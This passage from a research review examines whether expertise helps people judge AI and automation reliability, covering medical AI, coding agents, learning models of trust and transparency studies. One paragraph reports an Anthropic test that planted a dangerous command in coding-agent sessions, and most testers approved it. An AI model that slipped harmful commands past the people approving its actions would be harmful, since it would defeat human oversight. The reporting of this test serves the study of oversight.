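A smaller study, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), compared four experts with 18 other endoscopists, doctors who inspect the gullet with a camera. The doctors looked for early cancerous changes in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can develop into cancer. They then watched the videos again with an AI marking suspicious areas, and the researchers analysed how their answers changed. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

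| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI's advice | 71% | 68% |
| Corrected their own error when the AI was right | 28% (16 of 57) | 38% (70 of 183) |
| Gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 28% (5 of 18) | 29% (15 of 52) |
| Right with the AI's advice | 74% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 85% | 85% |

Non-experts accepted more of the correct advice, and the experts' lead disappeared. The experts had no visible advantage at resisting wrong advice. In these disagreements with the AI, experts accepted its advice 28% of the time whether it was right or wrong, so on these figures the non-experts were slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

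The figures for experts are very uncertain because they come from four people. With only 18 cases of wrong advice, the true rate at which experts gave way to it could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 51%. The experts may also have made their initial errors on harder videos, where even a specialist struggles to recognise the right answer when shown it.

Looking at all the videos avoids that last problem, because it also gives experts credit for answers they got right before seeing the advice. This comparison shows no advantage for experts either. Both groups ended up right 81% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, experts were right 33% of the time and non-experts 37%.

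Roser and colleagues instead stress that, when the AI was right, non-experts who changed their answers usually improved them, but experts more often changed a correct answer to a wrong one (5 of 21 changes, against 6 of 76 for non-experts). The researchers suggest that this reflects algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a computer's advice. But in those five cases the AI had agreed with the expert's first answer, and the data don't show that the expert changed it to defy the AI. The doctors could also watch a video again before answering, so a second look may have changed their minds.

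The experts were more confident than the non-experts throughout, regardless of how well they performed. That could explain why they used less of the correct advice. In interviews, endoscopists often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, beyond an impression that it "did not feel right".

### Hiring, finance and law

Experts seem at first to have a large advantage in a small study outside medicine. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tested a chatbot that continually estimates how much the user trusts it and compares this with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law. Eight had a background in the field and seven were doctoral students without one. The system classed a step as "well-calibrated" when the two estimates, both on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by no more than 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the field.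 Experts met this standard in 35 of 84 steps (42%) and non-experts in 6 of 60 (10%).

However, the study's design produced some of the miscalibration. The researchers set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a test of general knowledge. Participants' initial trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 0.658, so every session began in "under-trust", before the participant had seen any answers. From then on, an observer, whose role participants did not know, adjusted the trustworthiness score by hand.

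Each participant's trust score also mostly reflected behaviour. About 85% of the weight in each update came from whether the person accepted or rejected answers, and the rest came from ratings of qualities such as reliability. A "well-calibrated" expert was therefore someone whose pattern of acceptance happened to produce a score close to the one the observer had set. Ding and colleagues say that their findings describe the tool and not its users.

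On 25 occasions in the study, the trustworthiness score fell, usually because the observer had put a flaw into an answer. In 16 of these cases the participant's trust score did not change, and this happened among both experts and non-experts. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference, but there was no sign that a background in law or finance helped people notice when the answers got worse.

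### Software developers

Developers can often test an AI's work by running the code, but one trial shows how far skilled people can misjudge the help they are getting. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one.

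Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI.

AI was optional on the tasks where it was allowed, so the developers could have avoided the slowdown by working without it whenever it didn't help. They may have preferred to work more slowly with less effort, but their estimates show that they did not realise they were slower. Their closeness to the work may have improved their judgement a little, since outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted time savings of 39% and 38%. The trial had no novice developers, so it cannot show whether novices would have judged the tools better or worse.

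The trial also tested domain expertise more than experience with the system. Most of the developers had used AI chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor they mainly worked with. The trial also measured their estimates of overall usefulness, and a developer could be wrong about time saved but still be good at spotting bad code.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. They probably understated the benefit, because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026. A real speedup would bring the original developers' optimism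 closer to the truth, even if they had become no better at judging the tools.

Developers' estimates have since become more optimistic. The median respondent to a survey by METR (2026) reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, and METR suggests they may have been thinking of the earlier gap between how fast developers in the trial thought they worked and their measured speed. If so, knowing about that error did more to moderate the staff's estimates than skill did to moderate those developers' estimates.

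### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Many developers now delegate whole tasks to coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own. The developers have to decide when to step in. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, has studied how these decisions change with practice. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The interruption rate also rose, from about 5% to 9%.

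These figures measure experience with the system rather than skill in programming. Experienced users seem to check fewer actions in advance and to stop the agent more often once it is working. They may have learned when it goes wrong, but they may also give it harder tasks, and people who found it unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. To show that experienced users have better judgement, Anthropic would need to know how many interruptions were justified and how often users let the agent carry on when they should have stopped it.

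Approval rates also don't show how well people judge AI requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but most of those requests are probably safe. *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, describes a test in which Anthropic planted an obviously dangerous command in coding sessions by 1,053 paid professional testers. Only 13.6% of them blocked it. The reported results do not compare more and less skilled testers, but they show that professional testers can approve a plainly harmful command.

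Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does compare people with different levels of skill in the task. An AI model read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated each user's expertise at the task. An accountant who knew exactly what a script had to do could count as an expert without being a programmer. Unlike the doctors, these experts relied on the AI more. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices.

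When sessions ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, against 4% of novices'. This is only weak evidence that expertise makes people better at recognising and correcting the agent's mistakes, because the model rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to check, and by whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. People who caught mistakes were therefore more likely to be rated as experts.

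Some decisions people make with an agent, such as what to measure or how to interpret ambiguous results, have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. If each decision had two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time.

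Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake if both options were reasonable. But the result shows that professionals do not always resist AI advice as the dermatologists did. The dermatologists had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas people who delegate an analysis may not have formed a view before the agent makes its recommendation.

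## How does experience become an estimate of reliability?

An operator who has watched a system succeed and fail many times has to use that record to predict how it will perform on the next task. Psychologists model this as learning a probability from examples. In some of their models, long experience makes the estimate steadier but slower to change, while in others it makes almost no difference after the first few dozen uses.

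### Two ways of updating an estimate

The simplest model is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far that error moves the estimate. If the estimate is 0.90 and the rate is 0.1, one failure lowers it to 0.90 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.81, while one success raises it to 0.91.

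The failure moves the estimate nine times as far as the success does. This is proportionate, because a system that works 90% of the time produces nine successes for every failure, so the movements cancel out on average. After a failure, six successes in a row bring the estimate back from 0.81 to almost exactly 0.90.

The delta rule gives older outcomes less weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, the latest outcome makes up 10% of the estimate, the outcome ten trials earlier makes up 3.5%, and the last 22 outcomes together make up 90%. An operator with ten years of practice would therefore judge the system almost entirely on the last few dozen uses. The estimate would also keep fluctuating however long the operator had worked with the system. If the system were truly 90% reliable, the estimate would typically be off by about seven percentage points either way.

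In the usual form of the Bayesian alternative, the operator assumes that the system has one fixed reliability and estimates it as the share of successes in the whole record. The record can start with a few imaginary cases that represent what the operator expected beforehand. After 9 successes and 1 failure, the estimate is 0.90, and one more failure lowers it to 0.82 (9/11). After 90 successes and 10 failures, the estimate is also 0.90, but one more failure lowers it only to 0.89 (90/101).

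Counting is equivalent to a delta rule whose rate shrinks with practice. After *n* trials the rate is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1/11 after ten trials and 1/101 after a hundred. A long record helps while the system stays the same, because chance runs of failures barely change the estimate, but it also makes the estimate slow to adjust when the system changes. The table shows the average estimates of a delta-rule learner with a rate of 0.1 and of two people who count when a 90%-reliable system drops to 60% without warning.

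| Trials since the drop | Delta rule | Counting, after 100 earlier trials | Counting, after 1,000 earlier trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 70% | 87% | 90% |
| 50 | 60% | 80% | 89% |
| 100 | 60% | 75% | 87% |

The person with 1,000 earlier trials would need another 1,000 for their estimate to fall to 75%. If experts learned like this, the most experienced operators would be the last to notice that a system had got worse. The slowness comes from assuming that reliability never changes, not from Bayesian reasoning itself. An operator who knows that a software update or a dirty sensor can alter a system has good reason to give older trials less weight.

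### The vessel-classification experiments

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) studied how people update their estimates of reliability, using a simulated maritime task. Participants used a set of rules to sort vessels into six types, such as cargo ships. After each classification, they rated their confidence, saw an automated recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then saw the correct answer and used a slider to estimate the probability that the automation's next classification would be correct.

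The same group ran a companion experiment with the same task. The three experiments had eight conditions in total, and participants had to discover every change in reliability for themselves.

| Experiment | Condition | True reliability of the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | High start | 90% for 40 vessels, then 75% for 80 |
| Companion | Low start | 60% for 40 vessels, then 75% for 80 |
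| Switching | Constant | 75% for 160 vessels |
| Switching | High start | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 vessels each |
| Switching | Low start | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 vessels each |
| Dropping | Small drop | 90% for 40 vessels, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 |
| Dropping | Medium drop | 90% for 40 vessels, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 |
| Dropping | Large drop | 90% for 40 vessels, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 |

On average, people's estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The latest outcome had a large effect, so a single error sharply lowered the next estimate. This reaction made forecasts worse in this task, because the experimenters had fixed the number of correct recommendations in each short block, so an error made the next recommendation slightly more likely to be right. Outside a laboratory, errors may well come in clusters, and then a strong reaction to the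 latest one would help.

Participants accepted more advice when they rated the automation's reliability above their own. After a period of low reliability, however, their estimates and their acceptance of advice diverged.

People in other studies have also underrated imperfect systems. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that they expect automation to be perfect and so give its errors too much weight. Under the delta rule, for example, someone who learns at a rate of 0.2 from failures and 0.1 from successes could settle on an estimate of about 82% for a 90%-reliable system, and further experience would not correct it. In the vessel task, the slider may also have drawn answers towards the middle, because it returned to 50% before every judgement.

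### A fast learner and a slow learner

In 2024, researchers fitted eight models to the estimates of 240 participants in these experiments, after leaving out 20 who seemed not to have engaged with the slider. The models included the delta rule, the Bayesian counter, several in which people recall a few past outcomes instead of keeping a running estimate, and one that assumed no learning. The researchers scored each model on how closely it matched a person's estimates, with a penalty for extra adjustable parameters.

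The best model overall combined two delta rules, one with a low learning rate and one with a high learning rate. In this model, a person normally reports the estimate from the slower rule, but reports the faster rule's estimate when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the system has changed.

If both estimates start at 0.90, with a rate of 0.05 for the slow one and 0.5 for the fast one, and the threshold is 0.30, then one failure lowers the slow estimate to 0.86 and the fast one to 0.45. The gap exceeds the threshold, so the person says 45%. If a success follows, the slow estimate is still 0.86 but the fast one rises to 0.73, and the person says 86%. If a second failure follows, the fast estimate falls to 0.23 and the person says 23%.

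This explains how one error could change people's estimates so much when those estimates also followed the true reliability over dozens of vessels. A single delta rule could not match both patterns. The two-speed model ranked first in seven of the eight conditions and second in the other, where one participant's unusual answers caused the result. The Bayesian counter did badly because it gives the first outcome as much weight as the latest.

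The two-speed model does not describe everyone, though. One model fit clearly better than the rest for 83% of participants, but the best model varied greatly between people. Depending on the condition, one of the two delta-rule models fit best for 26% to 61% of these people. For 9% to 37%, the best fit was a model in which a person keeps the same estimate until the evidence against it becomes strong, then changes it in one step. A model with no learning fit best for 7% to 47%, perhaps because some students were not trying. Averaging people's estimates can hide these differences, because the average can form a smooth curve even when each person's estimate jumps at a different moment.

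All the participants were undergraduates at one Australian university, and none saw more than 160 recommendations. They had no other task, and the screen showed them every time whether the automation had been right. Nobody has shown which of these models fits an operator with years of practice on a system. The researchers who compared the models suspect that such operators become confident in their estimates and stop updating them until something notable happens, like the people who change their estimates in steps. If so, experts would disregard isolated errors that alarm a novice. They could also take longer to react to a small decline, since no single error would stand out.

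The automation's errors in this task were also unrelated to vessel type, so a single estimate of overall reliability was the right thing to learn. Most real systems, however, are more reliable in some situations than in others. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a model that allows for this, in which people store each use of a system in memory with the cues present at the time.

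### Small losses of reliability

Changes as large as those in the vessel task are fairly easy to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined much smaller ones. Sixty people checked smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable. In each of 12 scenarios, they first practised with the aid, usually for 60 trials, to learn how reliable it was. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had got worse.

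Even a 10-point loss had led to few reports after 20 trials. Under the model that Tan and colleagues fitted to the data, a typical participant had about a 14% chance of having pressed the button by then, whichever level the aid started from. The next table gives the chances by the end of the 100 trials, calculated from the same model.

| Loss of reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
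|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues summarise the results as a threshold, the loss of reliability at which the probability of a report reaches 50%. After 100 trials, the threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% reliability and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. They suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as chance.

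The threshold was lower for the less reliable aid because people were readier to report a decline, whether or not there was one, and not because they judged that aid better. Nearly a third of typical participants would have reported a decline that had not happened. If reports after a 5-point loss count as hits and reports after no loss count as false alarms, *d′* is about 1.0 for the aid that started at 75% and 1.5 for the one that started at 90%. People were therefore better at recognising a small decline in the more reliable aid, even though they were slower to report one.

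Part of the reason is statistical. In 100 trials, a fall in reliability from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors from 10 to 15, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it from 25 to 30. The second increase is harder to distinguish from luck, because the number of errors varies more by chance when errors are more common. If errors came at random, someone who counted every one and knew the original rate exactly would achieve a *d′* of about 1.5 with the better aid and 1.1 with the worse one. Participants came close to both figures. The comparison is rough, since they could press the button at any point, but it suggests they missed small losses mainly because 100 trials provide too little evidence.

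The conditions also made a decline easier to notice, because Tan and colleagues had asked participants to look for one and participants checked each output as they went. An operator who has other work to do and no particular reason to expect a decline will probably need more trials, or a larger decline, to notice it.

### Exposure and types of error

More exposure to a system improves an operator's estimate of its reliability only if the operator notices its errors. Suppose an aid raises a false alarm on 5% of trials and misses something on another 5%, and an operator notices every false alarm but only half of the misses. The aid will appear to fail 7.5% of the time when it fails 10% of the time, and more trials will make the operator more confident in the wrong figure. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines people's estimates of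 a decision aid's reliability under different amounts of exposure and with errors that are more or less noticeable.

Errors that operators notice can still affect their trust differently. On the road, a missed hazard can cause a crash, whereas a false alarm is usually a nuisance, so a driver may lose more trust after a miss even if both kinds of error are equally common. Trust ratings reflect both how often a system fails and how much its failures matter, which an operator needs to judge separately. Tan and colleagues also varied whether the aid's errors were false alarms or misses, but their threshold analysis combines the two.

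### Bad starts and first impressions

In the vessel task, a period of low reliability lowered people's estimates even after the automation had improved. A single delta rule with a rate of 0.1 cannot produce this, because after 40 vessels the earlier period would make up only 1.5% of the estimate. Counting can produce it, since someone who saw the automation get 55% of 40 vessels right and then 95% of the next 40 would estimate its reliability at 75%. A delta rule with a rate as low as 0.02 has a similar effect, because what happened before the improvement still makes up 45% of the estimate 40 vessels later. Caution after a bad period can also be sensible, since a system that has got worse once may do so again, as the automation did in the condition that started at 55%.

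Trust ratings show a similar pattern. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to judge, with advice from an aid, whether a briefly shown pattern contained more blue or orange. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials for 53 people, and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others. Trust declined in both groups. In a second experiment with another 49 people, the aid's reliability started at 70% and reached 100% by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose as the aid improved, then levelled off.

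Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using a system only once it is reliable enough. That seems reasonable, but the aid's low initial reliability may not fully explain their results. In the first block, people whose aid was 70% reliable trusted it less than people whose aid was right only half the time. They were also recruited separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Nobody in either experiment found out whether an answer had been right, which made it hard to notice the aid improving. The group that began at 50% became more accurate as the aid improved, so at least some of them were probably still using its advice while saying they trusted it less.

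A system's early errors can have more effect on users with domain expertise. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name supposedly from an image classifier. Nineteen of the names were correct. About half of the participants had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the rest knew little or nothing about the subject. Some saw all the correct names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust after every five images and estimated the classifier's accuracy at the end.

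The novices trusted the classifier about equally whether the correct or the wrong names came first, and overestimated its accuracy. Those with entomology training adjusted their trust as they saw its results. Their trust started high and fell as errors appeared when the correct names came first, but started low and rose only slightly when the wrong names came first, even though the last 19 names were all correct.

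Trained people who saw the errors first had low trust on average, but this alone does not show that first impressions last. A delta-rule learner would also give lower average ratings in that order, because its early ratings would be low and later ones would take time to recover. The delta rule cannot explain how low people's trust stayed. At a learning rate of 0.1, someone who began at 50% would have fallen to about 5% after the 21 errors but recovered to 87% by the end. One participant noticed the improvement but thought the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. Trained people can distinguish a near miss, such as confusing two similar butterflies, from a hopeless error, and may take a hopeless error as evidence about the whole system, which a model that only counts failures cannot represent.

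The final estimates complicate the idea that experts judge reliability better. Everyone had seen the same 40 names, so the order should not have affected their estimates of how many were right. But it clearly affected the trained participants, who guessed too high or too low depending on the order. Their knowledge kept them from consistently overestimating, as the novices did, but made them more sensitive to which outputs they saw first. Most were students and practitioners with no practice on this classifier, and two or three years of using it might have removed the effect of that first impression.

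### The limits of a clean record

Even an operator who remembers every outcome and weighs them all correctly learns little about rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

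(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. Someone who wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses needs 30,000 uses without a failure. At ten a day, that would take more than eight years, and a software update that changed the system's behaviour would start the count again.

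Only trials of the relevant kind count towards an estimate of reliability. For the Mach-E driver in San Antonio, these were encounters with a stopped car while travelling at about 75 mph, not miles driven. After ten such encounters without a failure, a failure rate of about 26% would still have been plausible. This figure comes from the exact calculation, because 3/*n* is a little too high when *n* is small.

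The delta rule does not include this limit. An operator who starts with a reliability estimate of 0.90 and learns at a rate of 0.1 will, after 100 successes in a row, put the chance of failure at less than three in a million, although 100 successes rule out only failure rates above about 3%. A manufacturer can establish a much lower bound by pooling operators' records. If 1,000 operators each use the same system 300 times without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 100,000 from their combined record, compared with one in 100 from each operator's own.

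## Why can experts see more of what a system is doing?

Operators can learn a system's reliability from its successes and failures only if they can tell when it is right. In the vessel task, the screen showed operators the correct answer every time. But a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and an airport screener who passes a bag usually never finds out what was in it. Without feedback, operators can still compare the system's answers with their own, and an expert's answers are a better standard. There is good evidence that people make this comparison. Knowing how the system works might also make them better judges of it, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

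### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Suppose an operator and a system answer the same yes-or-no questions. The operator is right with probability *p* and the system with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to be wrong when the operator is wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, an expert who is right 95% of the time will see agreement drop from 86% to 68%. A novice who is right 65% of the time will see it drop only from 62% to 56%. The formula is equivalent to (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*, so each point of accuracy the system loses lowers agreement by 2*p* − 1 points, which is 0.9 for the expert and 0.3 for the novice. Someone who guesses will agree with the system half the time, however accurate it is.

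The novice's smaller drop is also harder to distinguish from luck. If both know their earlier agreement rate, the expert needs about 21 cases, and the novice about 270, before the drop is twice the size of typical chance variation. Someone who learned the correct answer every time would need about 15, so the expert's own judgement is nearly as useful here as knowing the correct answers.

However, how often an operator agrees with a system depends on the operator's accuracy as well as the system's. An expert who blamed every disagreement on the system would rate a 90%-accurate system at 86%, and a novice who did so would rate it at 62%. To correct for this, operators must know their own accuracy, *p*. The system's accuracy is then *q* = (*A* − 1 + *p*)/(2*p* − 1), where *A* is the agreement rate. A novice who is right 65% of the time but thinks it is 75% would still rate the system at only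 74%.

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) suggests that people judge an adviser better if they give more weight to whether it agrees with the answers they feel sure of. Suppose the novice is sure about 30% of cases and right on 95% of those, but is close to guessing on the rest. On the sure cases, agreement with the system falls from 86% to 68%, as it does for the expert, and the novice needs about 70 cases in all, instead of 270, to notice that the system has got worse. This works only if the system has got worse on cases that novices find easy, because their sure answers will not reveal failures that occur only on difficult ones.

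Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can judge advisers without feedback. Forty-six people decided which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, then heard from one of four fictional advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback on individual answers. Over 500 trials, the more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups, even though the group without feedback had little information to judge them by. Participants were right about 71% of the time, so they would have agreed with the better advisers on an estimated 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. Their trust ratings also favoured the better advisers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

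The researchers had adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was about equally accurate. The experiment therefore shows that people can judge a system against their own answers, but not that experts do this better. Nourani, King and Ragan's insect experiment is more relevant to that claim, because people with entomology training responded more to the classifier's errors than novices did. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz players with AI partners, reports a calibration gap of 8% for high-skill players and 22% for low-skill ones. Players' trust also improved over seven rounds, so practice with the AI probably contributed.

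Experts' knowledge helps them judge a system only within their own field. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes research by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices at matching fingerprints, but no better with upside-down faces. Experts also have to compare the system's work with what they know. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) found that among 20 professionals, experts more often reviewed an AI's work critically, while novices more often checked it superficially or copied it. Experts may lose the skill they need to check a system's work if they leave the task to the system for long enough.

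### When people and systems make the same mistakes

The agreement formula fails when the operator and the system tend to get the same cases wrong. The table shows the most extreme overlap, in which the more accurate of the two is wrong only on cases that the other also gets wrong.

| | Agreement when the system is 90% accurate | Agreement when it is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, independent errors | 86% | 68% |
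| Expert, maximum overlap | 95% | 75% |
| Novice, independent errors | 62% | 56% |
| Novice, maximum overlap | 75% | 95% |

If the system's errors overlapped as much as possible with the operator's, a novice would agree with the system more often as it got worse. An expert who is wrong only 5% of the time would overrate the system but still notice the decline, because the expert would have few errors in common with it. Experts are most at risk of missing the system's errors in the hardest cases. If a tumour is hard to see on a scan, the radiologist and the software may both miss it, and software trained on experts' labels may have learned their mistakes.

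In practice, human and AI errors overlap. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with and without advice from GPT-4. Working alone, the tutors were wrong on 52% of the items that the AI got wrong, but only 25% of the items it got right. On these figures, they would have agreed with the AI 70% of the time, whereas the formula for independent errors predicts 62%. Anyone using that formula to estimate the AI's accuracy from agreement would have overestimated it.

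Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, showed that such overlap affects what people do. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in a speed-dating event would want to meet their dates again. People in a pilot study had felt sure about the first 20 predictions, but the majority had been wrong on six. Each person in the main study worked with one of three models, all of which were right on 14 of the 20. One model always gave the majority's answer, so it repeated all six mistakes. Another gave the majority's answer on only eight predictions but was right on all six that the majority got wrong.

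Nobody received feedback. On ten further predictions, where all three models gave identical advice, people were more willing to follow the model that had agreed with them most, and they thought it was more accurate. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people how accurate their model had been on the first 20 predictions. Reliance then depended mainly on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* reports a similar change in how people choose advisers. People overwhelmingly preferred accurate advisers when they received feedback, but otherwise preferred those who agreed with them, and in one of the two tasks they showed no preference for accuracy without feedback.

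### Understanding how the system works

Comparing answers reveals a failure only after the system has produced an output, but an operator who understands how the system works might predict it. In San Antonio, for example, a driver who knew the cruise control's rule for stationary vehicles could have expected a problem.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British railway signallers at work, all of whom had used Automated Route Setting (ARS) for at least five years. ARS is software that sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. It does not indicate which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to decide when to step in.

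The researchers watched each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded every five seconds whether he was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. Each signaller then rated his agreement with 19 statements, such as "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS". Signallers spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, but individuals ranged from 1% to 19%, even though the workstations were mostly running smoothly. The researchers compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. The first group said they understood ARS better, found it more predictable and trusted it more.

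Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more to trust than reliability does in real safety-critical systems, unlike in laboratory studies. But this contrast may come from how the studies were designed. Laboratory researchers usually vary the system's reliability, so it has a large effect on trust. These signallers all used the same software, so its reliability could explain little of the difference in trust between them.

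The signallers' answers may also reflect how much they liked ARS more than how well they knew it. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it does not show which route it will set. They were also more likely to feel certain that it would handle a situation even when they had no reason to expect this, which is closer to blind faith than calibrated trust. Balfe and colleagues did not test whether signallers could predict what ARS would do, or whether their interventions were necessary. How often a signaller intervenes may not be a stable measure either. One signaller they observed twice at the same smoothly running workstation intervened far more on one occasion than the other.

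The signallers all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it performs well when trains are disrupted. This result comes closer to showing good judgement, because they judged the software separately for different conditions, as an operator with good resolution would. But the researchers did not check these opinions against the software's record, and they had no novices to compare the signallers with.

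### Displays of reasoning and confidence

Designers can try to make a system understandable to everyone by showing how it reaches its advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 students who chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, its fuel use, how easily others could detect it, and conditions such as rain along its route. A software aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time.

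For half of the missions, students saw only how much importance the aid gave to each factor. For the other half, they also saw graphs of its calculations, which showed the conditions it had taken into account, so they could see its errors. If it had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph.

| | Without the calculations | With the calculations |
|---|---|---|
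| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected incorrect advice | 72% | 73% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) published a correction to the paper's summary table, which had the two figures for accepting correct advice the wrong way round.

Displaying the calculations raised the share of correct choices from about 82.5% to 86.5%. All but a fraction of a percentage point of that gain came from students accepting more correct advice. They caught only slightly more of the aid's errors, even though the display now contained the evidence.

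Half of the students also saw the aid's advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the aid's accuracy matched those figures. The students used the labels, rejecting 74% of incorrect advice labelled somewhat confident but only 64% of incorrect advice labelled highly confident. But they also rejected more correct advice when it was labelled somewhat confident, and overall they did no better than students who saw no labels.

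The labels could help only a little because the students were already good at the task, choosing correctly about 83% of the time in practice trials without the aid. If they had accepted all the high-confidence advice and ignored the rest, they would have been right on about 86.5% of missions, compared with the 85% they achieved. Confidence information may help more when it better distinguishes good advice from bad. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast their results with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots responding to ice on an aircraft. In that study, the aid's advice was right 89% of the time when it reported high confidence but only 25% when it reported low confidence. Pilots who saw these reports were less likely to follow bad advice than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Many rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was correct.

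Showing calculations does not always help. In two further experiments with the vehicle task, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that it did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell right advice from wrong. When they pooled six experiments from their research programme, they did find an improvement, which again came from accepting correct advice. They also let participants choose whether to see the calculations for each mission. Participants chose to see them only 41% of the time, more often when a mission seemed difficult, and having the choice did not make them more accurate.

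### Trust without accuracy

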